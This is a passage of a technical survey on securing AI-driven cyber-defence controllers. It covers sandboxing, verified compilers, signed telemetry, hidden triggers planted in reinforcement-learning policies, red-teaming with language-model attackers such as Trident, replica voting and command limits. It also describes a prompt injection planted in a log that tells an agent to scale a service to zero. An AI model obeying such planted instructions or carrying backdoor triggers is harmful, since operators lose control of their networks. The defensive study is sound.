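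SafeBPF's sandbox blocked all seven published exploits it was tested against. The SafeBPF paper also reports that 28 of the 41 eBPF vulnerabilities in the public database from 2010 to 2023 concerned memory safety. SafeBPF would help less with the runtime flaws in the larger 2026 dataset, because helper functions run outside the sandbox and work directly on kernel data. It also does not cover side channels or the kernel objects that some privileged programs can reach through helper functions. Those exclusions matter for cyber defence because a controller's filters may need such privileges.

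WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that offers a similar sandbox for ordinary programs. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can call only the functions that its host supplies. An operator could run a generated log parser this way and give it no function for opening files or network connections. The sandbox then depends on the host's functions and on the compiler that turns WebAssembly into processor instructions. Ebner describes two projects that reduce the dependence on the compiler. VeriWasm checks that compiled programs stay inside the sandbox, and vWasm is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output does so.

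### Programs that arrive with a proof

The eBPF verifier has to work out why a program is safe, which is one reason it has grown so large. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee proposed in 1996, the program's producer instead supplies a proof that the program obeys the receiving machine's rules. The receiver uses the program to derive a logical statement that must be true if the program is safe, then checks that the proof establishes that statement.

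For the read of bytes 26 to 29, the statement would be

if length ≥ 30, then 29 < length

The one-line proof is that 29 is less than 30, and 30 is at most the length. If an attacker changed the program to read byte 40 after the same comparison, the receiver would derive the condition "if length ≥ 30, then 40 < length". No valid proof of this condition exists, because it is false for a 35-byte packet.

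Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is mechanical, so the checker can be much smaller than a program that searches for proofs. The receiver does not need to trust the controller, its language model or its compiler, but it still has to trust the checker, the rules and the program that derives the statement to be proved. The controller also needs to find each proof quickly enough, which should be practical for a filter with a few comparisons but probably not for an automatic patch to a large service.

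### Compilers with a proof

A verified compiler comes with a general proof that covers every program it may compile, so nobody has to find a new proof for each filter. The best-known example is CompCert, a compiler for C. Its theorem states, in simplified form,

behaviours of the compiled program ⊆ behaviours of the source program

where the behaviours include the program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes. The compiled program may therefore do nothing that the source does not allow. The guarantee does not apply once the source program makes an error with no defined result, such as reading outside an array.

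CompCert compiles a program before it runs. Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie (2023), in *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT*, reused its proofs for FM-JIT, a JIT compiler. A component called the monitor first interprets the program, carrying out its instructions one at a time without translating them. When a function looks worth speeding up, the monitor passes it to CompCert and later runs the compiled version. The proof shows that switching between interpreted and compiled code never produces a behaviour that the original program does not allow. The rule for choosing functions needs no proof, because a poor choice affects only speed.

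Barrière and colleagues used the proof system Coq, in which some tasks, such as placing instructions in memory and jumping to them, are impossible to write. They specified these tasks mathematically, implemented them in C and left the C code unproved. The user also has to trust the assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, and the tool that converts the Coq program into one that can run. The source language is small, and its only values are 64-bit whole numbers.

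Ebner accepted a weaker guarantee to build a more complete program, SafeJIT, which runs a subset of JavaScript on RISC-V and x86-64 processors. SafeJIT records the types of value that appear while it interprets a function, then compiles a version that relies on those types. For example, if an addition has only received whole numbers, the compiled code checks that the inputs are still whole numbers, then uses whole-number addition. If the check fails, the engine returns to the interpreter. The compiler also removes checks that appear redundant. If it removes one that was needed, the program may treat a number as a memory address, which is how many attacks on browsers begin.

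The theorem states that SafeJIT never crashes, whatever program it runs. In the proof's model, crashes include illegal instructions, memory access without permission and malformed requests to the operating system. The proof covers the finished executable and all the code it can generate. The first part describes the JIT compiler as a mathematical function and shows that its output is safe for every valid program and every record of past types. The second part shows that the real compiler writes exactly the instructions this function specifies.

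| | FM-JIT | SafeJIT |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof excludes | Any behaviour that the source program does not allow | Crashes, for any JavaScript program |
| Can compiled code give a wrong answer? | No, if the trusted parts are correct | Yes |
| Still trusted | The conversion from Coq, the C routines and the assembler | Models of the processor and of Linux, and the proof checker; on x86-64, also a script that extracts the program's contents |
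| Source language | A small language with whole numbers | A subset of JavaScript |

SafeJIT has about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof. AI agents wrote all of it in four weeks, directed by one researcher who sent about 180 prompts. By comparison, Ebner cites about 20 person-years for seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of full correctness. On x86-64, SafeJIT's compiled code ran 2.6 to 9.3 times as fast as its own interpreter. Google's V8 engine, which powers the Chrome browser, was roughly three times as fast as SafeJIT's compiled code on one of the four tests, but not on the others.

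The proof initially relied on a model of the machine that was wrong in two ways. It left out the processor's instruction cache, which can hold old instructions after a program writes new ones, and it assumed that the operating system would never use high memory addresses, which SafeJIT could not store in full. An AI agent based on a different AI model pointed out both errors. After the machine model was corrected, the proof failed until the agents repaired the code. A mathematical proof therefore also has a root of trust, which is its description of the hardware and operating system. An AI agent also wrote the SafeJIT paper. When the paper appeared, Ebner had not released the engine or the proofs, so outsiders could not yet check them.

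Neither compiler handles eBPF. The closest work Ebner describes is Jitterbug, which verified Linux's eBPF compilers one instruction at a time and found many bugs. An operator could avoid JIT compilers by interpreting eBPF programs instead, but Lim and Han report that the interpreter has its own vulnerabilities and that most Linux distributions disable it on common processors.

### A safe filter that blocks the login server

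Suppose the infected laptop has the address 10.0.4.37 and the company's login server has the address 10.0.4.20. The controller decides to block the laptop. The generated filter should compare all 32 bits of each packet's source address with the laptop's, but it compares only the first 26. It therefore drops traffic from all 64 addresses between 10.0.4.0 and 10.0.4.63. The login server's replies no longer cross the gateway, and employees in other parts of the company cannot log in.

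The filter has one wrong number, but it still checks that the packet is at least 30 bytes long, reads only bytes 26 to 29, contains no loop and returns a valid answer. The table shows how each protection handles this filter.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the generator | Pass | The approved generator made the mistake |
| Signature | Pass | Nobody altered the filter afterwards |
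| W⊕X | Pass | The compiler installed the code in the normal way |
| eBPF verifier | Pass | Every memory access is valid |
| Proof of memory safety | Pass | The statement about packet length is true |
| Verified compiler | Pass | The compiled code faithfully repeats the source's mistake |
| Sandbox | Pass | Dropping packets is the filter's job |
| Rule protecting the login server | Fail | The filter drops packets from 10.0.4.20 |
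| Comparison with the controller's request | Fail | The filter blocks 64 addresses instead of one |
| Replay of recorded login traffic | Fail | The filter drops the server's replies |

The rule protecting the login server can be written as a condition on every possible packet p:

if source(p) = 10.0.4.20, then filter(p) = pass

An automated solver can search for a packet that breaks this condition. The search is feasible because a small eBPF filter has a limited number of paths and reads only a few bytes. In this example, any packet from the login server that is long enough to contain an address breaks the condition, so the executor refuses to install the filter.

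The comparison with the controller's request is stricter:

filter(p) = drop exactly when source(p) = 10.0.4.37

This catches the mistake even if nobody has listed the login server as important, because the filter also blocks 63 addresses that were not in the controller's request. For this to work, the controller must output its request separately from the code, in a form the solver can use.

A replay test is a simpler check, in which the executor runs the filter on recorded traffic without applying its decisions and counts the packets it would have dropped. The recording has to include traffic from every essential service. If the login server sends 0.5% of all packets, a random sample of 600 has about a 5% chance of containing none of them, so the operator should deliberately add examples from each service. A replay can also miss a filter that starts blocking the server at nine o'clock tomorrow.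 The solver would catch that filter if the condition it checks covered every possible time as well as every possible packet.

Maps complicate all three checks. A filter that reads blocked addresses from a map may pass the checks while the map is empty, then block the login server after the next update, so the executor has to check map updates too.

The comparison also cannot detect a bad request. If a corrupted policy requests a filter that blocks the login server, 10.0.4.20, a correct generator will produce that filter, and it will match the request. Only the rule protecting the login server, or a replay that includes the server's traffic, would then stop it. But that rule would also prevent the controller from isolating the server after an intruder had taken it over, so the operator needs another way to authorise that step, such as human approval.

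## False observations, poisoned training and exploitable policies

A controller can pass every integrity check and still isolate the wrong machine. Hashes, signatures and attestation identify the code, the weights and the sender of each report, but do not test whether a decision is right. Intact code can make wrong decisions for four reasons. In the table's examples, an intruder controls a web server and wants to reach a file server.

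| Cause | Example | What integrity protections contribute | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor data | The web server reports an attack by the file server that never happened | Signatures stop other machines from reporting in the web server's name | The web server can sign a false report |
| Genuine data arranged to mislead | The intruder noisily attacks a printer to keep the controller busy | Investigators get a reliable record | Every report is true |
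| Hidden trigger | The policy waits whenever one rare combination of alerts appears | Hashes show that nobody changed the policy after approval | The approved policy already contained the trigger |
| Ordinary weakness | The policy copes badly with intruders who return to machines they already control | An enclave makes the weights harder to copy and study | The weakness remains |

### Signed telemetry and false reports

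To sign telemetry, the alerts and measurements that sensors send, an operator gives every sensor its own key, preferably in a security chip. The sensor signs each report together with the machine's identity, the time and a number that rises by one each time. The controller checks the signature inside its enclave before it decodes the report. An intruder on another machine then cannot forge the report, and the administrator of the central log server cannot edit it or send it twice. If every sensor also sends a signed "nothing to report" message every 30 seconds, the controller can notice a silenced sensor within about one decision cycle.

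A signature identifies who sent a report but doesn't establish that the report is true. Suppose the intruder has administrator rights on the web server and writes log entries that describe an attack by the file server. The web server's sensor is unaltered, so it passes attestation. It reads the false entries, matches them to its detection rules and signs an alert. The controller verifies the signature and isolates the file server, so the intruder has taken the file server offline without gaining access to it.

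The controller can reduce this risk by comparing reports from sensors that a single intruder is unlikely to control. For example, the switch between the two servers can report whether the file server contacted the web server. If the switch recorded no connection, the controller should treat the web server as possibly compromised. But the switch cannot monitor activity inside either machine or read encrypted traffic, so it can often confirm a connection but not an attack. A second monitoring program on the web server would add little, because the intruder could feed false data to both.

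Agreement between weak sensors also adds less than it may seem to. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, assessed the alerts in the CAGE 4 simulator. They flagged a host from its first alert until the defender cleaned it. Intruders were present on 20.8% of the defended hosts on average, and on 28.5% of the flagged ones. An alert of this quality multiplies the odds of an intrusion by about 1.5, so if n independent sources agree,

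odds of an intrusion ≈ 0.263 × 1.52ⁿ

When two sources agree, the probability that a host is compromised rises to about 38%, and when three agree, it rises to about 48%. If a controller waited for three sources to agree, about half the hosts it isolated would still be healthy, and an intruder could prevent any response by silencing one source. Real sensors may be better or worse than the simulated ones, but a few reliable sensors are probably more useful than many weak ones.

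### True reports that mislead

An attacker can also mislead a controller with real events. They might attack an unimportant machine to draw attention away from their target, or do something suspicious on an important machine so that the controller shuts it down. Cross-checking does not help here, because every working sensor will confirm the event. Signed telemetry only helps investigators reconstruct the attack afterwards.

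Restoring a host in CAGE 4 takes five steps, during which the policy that ordered the restoration can do nothing else. An attacker who provokes one unnecessary restoration therefore gains five steps to act elsewhere in the defending agent's part of the network. Rice and colleagues studied the two defenders with published weights: KEEP, which represents the network as a graph, and H-MARL Expert, in which a fixed rule chooses between specialised policies. Judging by their figures, H-MARL Expert's five agents are busy about 52% of the time against the simulator's standard attacker.

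KEEP restores about 77 hosts per episode, and an intruder is present in only 45.6% of those cases. It therefore causes about 42 unnecessary outages per episode, even though the standard attacker does not try to provoke them. An attacker who did try could probably cause more, but the study did not test this.

Training on false alerts made the policy in the Swedish range more cautious. Those alerts came from ordinary office work, so the result does not show how the policy would respond to an attacker who chose which alerts to trigger.

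### Hidden triggers

A policy with a hidden trigger behaves normally until it receives a particular pattern of observations, then takes an action the attacker chose. The supply attacker can plant the trigger by altering the training data, the simulator or a component the developer reuses. Because the trigger is already in the weights when the operator approves them, the hash check can detect later tampering but not the trigger.

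A doctoral thesis from Cardiff University studies hidden triggers in policies trained by reinforcement learning, with experiments in MiniGrid (a set of small grid worlds) and Atari video games. Policies in these settings observe a grid or a picture, while a defence policy may receive only a few coded facts about each host. The experiments therefore don't show whether a trigger would work as reliably in a defence policy, or how easily an operator could find it.

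Ordinary tests are likely to miss a trigger. In CAGE 2, for example, the observation has 52 bits, and if a trigger requires particular values in 20 of them, only about one random test input in a million contains it. The operator could instead start from a normal observation and try every small change to it. At a million tests per second, changing up to five bits takes 3 seconds, because there are about 2.9 million combinations. Changing exactly ten bits gives 15.8 billion combinations and takes more than four hours, and the operator would have to repeat the search from many starting points.

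A search for triggers also needs a way to recognise a wrong action. A sound policy often changes its action when alerts change, so a different action does not prove that a trigger exists. Other detection methods look for unusual activity inside the neural network, but a rare, genuine attack may also cause it. If the policy remembers earlier steps, the trigger could be a sequence of events, which would make the search much larger.

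Data provenance is a record of where the training material came from and what the developer did with it. For a learned controller, the training system could sign

(data hash, simulator hash, training code hash, random seeds, weight hash)

With records of the data used to train each policy, an operator can identify and withdraw every policy trained on data later found to be poisoned. Running the training in an attested enclave would make these records harder to falsify. They still would not show that the data was clean, because a genuine recording of an attack contains whatever the attacker chose to do while the sensors were running.

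Research software does not yet meet this standard. Rice and colleagues found nothing that ties KEEP's published weights to a particular training run, and no record of how long training lasted. By default, the published training program builds a slightly smaller network than the one in the weight file. It also leaves some random choices unseeded, so nobody can repeat a run exactly.

The auditors repaired some of these faults and trained KEEP three times with different seeds and no poisoning. The average scores were −317, −219 and −190, where zero is the best possible, compared with −191 for the published weights. Because scores vary this much between unpoisoned runs, an operator could not tell from the score alone whether somebody had interfered with the training.

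### Trident

An attacker does not need a trigger if the policy already has weaknesses. In *TRIDENT*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) looked for such weaknesses by training a separate attacker against each of five defenders, whose weights stayed frozen. Four of the defenders ran in CAGE 4, where the number of machines and their vulnerabilities change between episodes. The fifth ran in the CyberWheel simulator, which the researchers set up with 15 machines in three subnets.

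A Trident attacker consists of three language models. One summarises the log of an earlier attack, another proposes a strategy, and the third turns the strategy into a program. The program runs against the defender for a whole episode. Only the strategy model, which has 7 billion parameters, learns from the results, and its reward is based on the progress visible in the log. The program decides which host to target and what to attempt next, while the simulator's existing attacker carries out the individual steps.

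The table shows the defenders' average scores, so a lower score means a more successful attack. KEEP is a version that Masukawa and colleagues retrained, HMARL3 is H-MARL Expert, HMARL4 is another hierarchical defender, and MARL is a simpler team of independent policies.

| Attacker | KEEP | HMARL3 | HMARL4 | MARL | CyberWheel defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's default | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | 4,575 |
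| GPT-4o | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 1,919 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, without training | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 2,108 |
| The same model, told to reason step by step | −367 | −200 | −738 | −341 | 1,729 |
| Reinforcement learning without a language model | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | −66 |
| Trident | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 36 |

Trident did the most damage to all four CAGE 4 defenders, and the other methods were less consistent. GPT-4o worsened the four defenders' scores by 49% on average, but HMARL4 did slightly better against it than against the default attacker. That improvement is smaller than the variation between GPT-4o's runs, so it may be chance. HMARL4 also did better against the attacker that used only reinforcement learning, by a margin too large to be explained by chance. However, that attacker did slightly more damage than Trident in CyberWheel.

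The comparison between language models is weak evidence of their relative ability. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Masukawa and colleagues had developed their prompts around the smaller model. However, their scoring favoured the untrained language models, because it excluded those models' failed programs but counted failed programs against Trident.

Trident's headline result for CAGE 4 is an average degradation of 628%. This figure averages four percentages, so it gives great weight to defenders that began with small losses. The sum of the four losses rises from about 1,447 to 6,892 points, a smaller but still severe increase of 376%.

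The CyberWheel result also depends on the simulator's scoring rules. By default, both sides gain points when the attacker hits a decoy. In an early version, Trident's attacker collected these points repeatedly, and both scores rose together. After Masukawa and colleagues added a penalty for hitting decoys, the attacker learned to abandon suspicious hosts. The fall in the defender's score therefore shows mainly that its decoys stopped working.

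An enclave that keeps the weights secret could make this kind of attack harder to prepare. Each CAGE 4 attacker practised against a copy of its defender for about 1.2 million simulated steps. At one step every 30 seconds, the same practice on a live network would take about 417 days. The attacker could still practise on a similar policy and hope that both policies share the weakness.

### A simpler attacker and a better-informed defender

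Finding a weakness may not require a trained attacker. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker called Wrecker by hand, changing the probabilities in the standard attacker. Wrecker gains full control of hosts sooner, returns more often to hosts it already controls, and spends more time disrupting services. H-MARL Expert averaged −843 against Wrecker, close to its −850 against Trident. The score of KEEP's published version fell from −187 to −1,116, a smaller drop than Masukawa and colleagues found when they tested their retrained version against Trident.

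A harsher attacker might lower any defender's score, so these results alone do not prove that the policies are poor. Rice and colleagues also tested a simple rule that could see exactly which hosts Wrecker controlled, and their figures imply that it averaged about −275. No real sensor system could supply perfect information, but the result shows that most of the two defenders' losses were avoidable in principle. Better observations and a better policy could each reduce those losses, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

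### Red-teaming an automated response system

Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, tested H-MARL Expert in CAGE 4 as a stand-in for the automated response products that companies use. In their attacker, a language model usually set a goal every 20 steps, and a small policy chose each action. They ran 200 episodes for each version and counted an episode as a success if the attacker compromised at least one host beyond its starting point.

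| Attacker | Successful episodes out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) with a learned policy | 200 |
| The same, with written lessons from earlier episodes | 199 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, a security model, with a learned policy | 188 |
| The same, with written lessons from earlier episodes | 182 |
| QwQ-32B, the best language model working alone | 60 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) working alone | 2 |
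| Learned policy working alone | 0 |

Only six of 14 language models succeeded at least once without a learned policy. Foundation-Sec-8B attempted 21,746 attack actions on its own and succeeded in 13 episodes. The learned policy on its own spent nearly every step looking for more machines. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that neither approach is sufficient by itself, but they did not adjust the rewards to suit a policy working alone. In the Trident experiments, reinforcement learning without a language model harmed three of the four CAGE 4 defenders, so the learned policy's failure probably reflects Shaikh and colleagues' set-up.

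Compromising one host is also an easy criterion for success, because H-MARL Expert restores a host only after it finds malicious files there, when the attack has already succeeded. The success rates do not measure how long the attacker kept the host or how much damage followed. Shaikh and colleagues also give no success rate for the simulator's standard attacker, so a rate of 100% shows that the combined attacker reliably gets past the first stage, but not that it is more dangerous than the attacker the defender was trained against.

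Neither this attacker nor Trident could forge sensor reports or interfere with the defender's training, so both studies measure weaknesses in the policy. An attacker who could also falsify observations might do more damage.

### How far simulator results carry over

In their audit, Rice and colleagues found several ways a CAGE 4 score can mislead. The simulator ignores, without an error message, any command sent to an agent still carrying out an earlier one. It also deducts one point for every restore command, even an ignored one. The scoring tables for contestants omit this penalty, which accounts for 41.4% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker.

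Both published defenders check whether an agent is busy before sending a command. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL Expert, its score fell by 146 points, even though the simulator carried out the same actions as before in every episode.

This fault may also have affected the comparison in which language-model defenders did much worse than reinforcement-learning ones. Castro and colleagues' prompt gave the language model no option to sleep, and their analysis of one episode includes many commands issued while an earlier action was still running, which the simulator would have ignored. It is unknown how much of the difference in score this explains.

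KEEP's score is also uncertain because it chooses its actions partly at random and the official test does not fix those choices. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.65-point gap between the top two entries in the original contest. The same KEEP weights score −187 when the policy samples its actions from its probabilities and −552 when it always takes the most probable action. Rice and colleagues examined five published tables of CAGE 4 results, and none gave all the details needed for a fair comparison.

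Trident's table was one of the five. The settings stored with the retrained KEEP file in Trident's public repository differ from those in the paper, and the auditors could not tell whether that file produced the published result. But Trident changed scores by hundreds or thousands of points, far more than chance or the restore charge is likely to explain. The finding that these defenders cope badly with a changed attacker therefore looks sound within the simulator, though small differences between defenders look unreliable.

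McFadden and colleagues give reasons for caution about applying simulator results elsewhere. Of the 66 papers they reviewed, 27 used environments that were at least partly too simple, and 36 did not fully allow for conditions that change over time. They also used a fast version of the CAGE 2 simulator to test how much its fixed turn order matters. A policy trained to move before the attacker scored an average of −17.2 in that order, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first.

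Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that uses reinforcement learning to choose its responses, so nobody can compare these scores with results from working networks. Trident's percentages should not serve as forecasts, because the gap between simulators and real machines affects attackers as well as defenders. Still, the results are a good reason for operators to test a policy against attackers that were not used in its training.

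### Training against more than one attacker

In adversarial training, developers try to remove a policy's weaknesses by training it against attackers that exploit them. They train an attacker against the current policy, add it to a collection, retrain the policy against the whole collection and repeat the process. Keeping the older attackers helps prevent the policy from losing its ability to handle them.

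McFadden and colleagues tested a simple version with two scripted attackers, one that went straight for the critical server and one that tried to take over the whole network on the way. The table shows the defender's average score.

| Attacker used in training | Direct attacker | Roaming attacker | Random mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Roaming | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
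| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

A defender trained against both attackers did better against each one than a policy trained only on the other, but worse than a policy trained only on that attacker. On the random mix, its advantage over the policy trained on the direct attacker was only 1.2 points, well within the margin of error. The gain is modest even with two known attackers, and the experiment did not include an attacker that adapted to the new policy.

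In the CAGE 4 audit, a harder test, Rice and colleagues continued training KEEP's published weights against Wrecker. Three runs improved the average score by 26, 72 and 109 points. Wrecker had added about 928 points to KEEP's loss, so the extra training recovered between 3% and 12% of that increase. Longer training or a better method might recover more. Against a milder version of Wrecker, one run improved the score by 70 points, but the other two worsened it by 52 and 124 points, even though they had trained against that attacker. An operator therefore has to test each retrained policy before signing it, and keep the previous version in case the new one is worse.

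## Replicas, fallbacks and limits on what the controller may do

Integrity checks and retraining cannot guarantee that a controller issues only sound commands, so an operator also needs protections that work after the controller has failed. The operator can run several controllers and act only when enough of them agree. The operator can also limit which commands the executors accept, whoever sends them.

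### Replicas that crash and replicas that lie

A replica is a copy of the controller on its own machine. Replication is simplest when replicas fail only by crashing, but even then two are not enough. If the link between them breaks, each may treat the other as crashed, and both may start issuing commands. Engineers therefore usually use 2f + 1 replicas to survive f crashes, and a decision counts only once a majority has stored it. If a broken link cuts off one of three replicas, the other two can continue and the isolated one has to stop.

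A simple majority does not work if an attacker controls a replica, because that replica can send different messages to different recipients (a Byzantine fault). Suppose replica A proposes "isolate the mail server", replica B proposes "wait", and the attacker controls replica C. Any one replica may be down, so A and B must each be able to decide after hearing from only one other replica. While messages between A and B are delayed, C sends A a vote to isolate and sends B a vote to wait. A then has two of three votes for isolating the server, and B has two of three for waiting.

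With four replicas, a decision needs three votes. Any two groups of three have at least two members in common, and at most one of those is corrupt. The honest one votes only once, so the two groups cannot approve different commands. In general, if f of the n replicas may be corrupt, a decision can wait for only n − f votes, because the corrupt replicas may stay silent. Two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members, which must include an honest one:

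n − 2f ≥ f + 1, so n ≥ 3f + 1

Trusted counters reduce the requirement to 2f + 1 replicas. Each replica has a small enclave that signs every outgoing message with the next number in a sequence and never uses a number twice. C can no longer send "isolate" to one replica and "wait" to another under the same number, and a recipient that finds a gap in the numbers waits for the missing message. Two groups then need only one member in common, even a corrupt one, so three replicas can tolerate one corrupt member. Tolerating two takes five replicas instead of seven. The saving depends on the enclave, because an attacker who rolls back the counter or extracts its signing key can send conflicting messages again.

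The executors also have to check the vote. Each should act only on a command that f + 1 replicas have signed, since at least one of those replicas is honest. The replicas have to agree on the observation too, because honest replicas that receive different alerts may choose different commands. If the policy chooses partly at random, as KEEP does in CAGE 4, the replicas also need the same random numbers.

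### Shared causes of failure

Suppose an attacker compromises each of three replicas with probability p, independently of the others. As with three attestation verifiers, the chance that the attacker controls a majority is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.05, that chance is 0.00725, about a seventh of the risk with one controller.

Now add a cause that compromises every replica at once, with probability c = 0.03. The chance of losing the majority becomes

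c + (1 − c) × 0.00725 ≈ 0.037

| | Independent failures only | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 0.0500 | 0.0785 |
| Three replicas | 0.0073 | 0.0370 |
| Five replicas | 0.0012 | 0.0311 |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. The shared cause accounts for most of the remaining risk, and no number of replicas can bring the total below 0.03. An operator who already has three replicas would gain more by making the shared cause less likely than by adding two machines.

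Identical weights are one such shared cause, both for replicas and for agents on separate hosts. A hidden trigger, or a weakness like the one Trident found, leads every honest replica to choose the same bad command, and the executors carry it out because the vote is unanimous. The replicas may also share a log decoder, an administrator or an update-signing service, and a flaw in any of these can defeat every replica.

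Using different models reduces this risk, but each additional policy needs its own training, tests, approval and protected weights. Du and Kiekintveld needed three days to train one policy, so three would take nine days of training time at that rate. Changing only the random seed is the easiest way to produce different policies, but their quality varies, as Rice and colleagues found when they retrained KEEP. Policies trained in the same simulator will probably also share weaknesses caused by what it leaves out.

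Sound policies can also disagree. One may isolate a machine, another restore it and a third wait, so the operator needs a rule for votes without a majority. Requiring agreement makes the defence less likely to respond to real attacks. Suppose two independent policies each order a needless isolation in 10% of cases without an attack and miss 10% of attacks. If executors act only when both agree, needless isolations fall to 1%, but missed attacks rise to 19%.

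*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes C-MADF, a system with one policy that focuses on stopping threats and another trained to be cautious. When the two disagree strongly, a person decides. C-MADF also restricts the order of actions, so neither policy can respond drastically without first gathering evidence. On one dataset of recorded traffic from internet-connected devices, its false-positive rate was 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods.

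Both policies in C-MADF depend on the same model of cause and effect, which the system learns from past logs, so an attacker who distorts that model can mislead both. Zhang and colleagues' threat model limits how much of the history an attacker can poison and excludes compromise of the defence software itself. The second policy therefore guards against confusing evidence but not against a corrupted controller.

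*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) divides network access decisions among several language-model agents. The agents that check identities, certificates and threats can each refuse a request. The system grants a request only if every agent consulted agrees and a combined trust score passes a threshold. Roy and colleagues report 95% accuracy in tests and argue that a compromised agent can at worst deny service. However, a single orchestrating agent chooses which agents to consult and issues the final decision, so it remains a single point of failure.

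The rule that any agent can refuse makes sense for access requests, where wrongly refusing is usually safer than wrongly granting. If any agent could also isolate machines on its own, one corrupted agent could take the whole network offline. Isolation and release therefore need separate voting rules.

### Limits outside the controller

Limiting the controller's commands doesn't require a second model, but the limit has to be enforced where a corrupted controller cannot change it. The simplest limit is a list of allowed actions. A controller that only needs to isolate machines should not have credentials that let it erase them.

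The details of a command matter as much as its type. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies this to language-model agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a cluster of machines. An agent may have a good reason to change how many copies of an application are running, but setting the number to zero switches the application off. The framework therefore checks the arguments of every command. It also assumes throughout that an attacker already controls the agent.

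Commands pass through two checkpoints. A gateway checks the agent, the action and its arguments against written rules. The Kubernetes server then applies its own overlapping rules, which should hold even if an attacker steals a credential and bypasses the gateway. In one worked example, an attacker plants an instruction in a log to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. A separate agent with read-only access reads the log and passes a summary to the main agent. If the main agent follows the instruction anyway, the gateway and the server should each refuse the command.

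Podala Narasimha also limits how many changes each agent may make per period. A circuit breaker stops the agent after repeated refusals, repeated failed repairs of the same object or a change that does not improve the original problem. These limits cover accidents as well as attacks, such as when an agent keeps restarting an application whose real fault is in a database.

The framework has been assessed only on paper, through a table of threats and four imagined attacks, and Podala Narasimha reports no measured success rates or delays. A gap in the sample rules shows why testing matters. The sample server rule covers only identities in the agents' own section of the cluster, but in the proposed design separate tool servers make the changes under their own identities. Podala Narasimha calls for rules that cover both, but an operator who copied the sample unchanged could lose the second checkpoint.

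For a cyber-defence controller, the most useful budget is probably a cap on the number of machines isolated per hour. An executor on one host cannot count commands sent to others, so a small separate program would have to issue a signed permit for each isolation, and executors would refuse any isolation without one. That program is another central component, but it only has to count, and it never reads log text that an attacker may have written.

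A compromised controller capped at 20 machines an hour would need about 4,000 hours, or more than five months, to isolate the almost 80,000 devices reportedly erased at Stryker. The same cap would slow a sound controller during a fast outbreak. An attacker could also provoke 20 needless isolations and then move freely for the rest of the hour, so the controller needs a way to ask a person for more permits. A cap also treats all machines alike, but losing one login server may be worse than losing 20 laptops, so essential machines need their own rules.

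### Reversible actions first

Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, sort actions by how hard they are to undo. In their system, a learned policy investigates suspicious logins and a language model explains its findings to an analyst. The policy cannot reach a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. Responses then fall into three tiers:

- reading logs and other data, which the system does automatically;
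- reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, which needs the approval of a second language model called the critic;
- high-stakes steps, such as disconnecting a host, which need a person's approval.

The system must write a script to undo each action it proposes. It is also meant to test containment on a simulated copy of the network first, to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only DNS server. A kill switch returns the network to rule-based logging in under a minute.

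Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no tests of the undo scripts, the simulated network or the kill switch. They also contradict themselves about approval, requiring a person to approve every change to the infrastructure in one passage but letting the system carry out reversible containment automatically in another. An operator would have to decide which rule applies before deployment, because it determines what a corrupted policy could do without human approval.

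Reversing an action does not always undo the harm it caused. One command can reconnect a hospital's records server, but patients whose surgery was cancelled during the outage still face a delay. Executors can limit such harm by ending each isolation after a set time unless the controller renews it, though an attacker who stops the controller from renewing it can then return a compromised machine to the network.

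### Approval and the speed of attack

Requiring a second person to approve destructive commands protects against a corrupted controller as well as a stolen password. According to Help Net Security's *Secure endpoint management systems immediately, CISA urges*, CISA's advice after the Stryker attack recommends this approval for erasing devices and for changing applications, scripts, access roles and configurations. Access roles matter because an intruder who can create administrator accounts could otherwise approve their own commands.

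Each approval should apply to one exact command. In the Kubernetes framework, it covers a hash of the action and its arguments, so nobody can reuse an approval for one machine to erase another. Approvals also expire after a time.

Waiting gives the attacker time. If an intrusion doubles in size every 5 minutes, a 15-minute wait for approval leaves eight times as many compromised machines. In a simple model, asking first is worthwhile when

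q × L > (1 − q) × r × a

where q is the probability that the command is wrong, L is the harm from carrying out a wrong command, r is the harm for each minute a real attack continues, and a is the approval time in minutes. The model assumes that the approver catches every mistake.

SENTINEL-RL's policy had a precision of 0.91 on recorded logins, so about 9% of its positive verdicts were wrong. With q = 0.09, r = 1 and a = 15, the right-hand side is 13.65. If wrongly isolating a laptop does 5 units of harm, the left-hand side is 0.45, and the controller should act at once. If wrongly erasing a server does 500 units of harm, the left-hand side is 45, and the controller should wait. Often it can isolate the server immediately and ask a person whether to erase it, which stops the attack spreading from that server while the approver decides.

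Published response times may leave out the wait for human approval. The abstract of *SENTINEL-RL* gives a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that includes this approval, but the detailed timings end when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. Of the 6.33 seconds, writing the explanation takes 3.78 and triggering the alert takes 2.31. The alert requires 25 logins from one machine within 10 seconds, and the test supplied 10 events a second, so most of the 2.31 seconds was spent waiting for enough events to arrive. An intruder who logged in twice a second would not trigger the alert.

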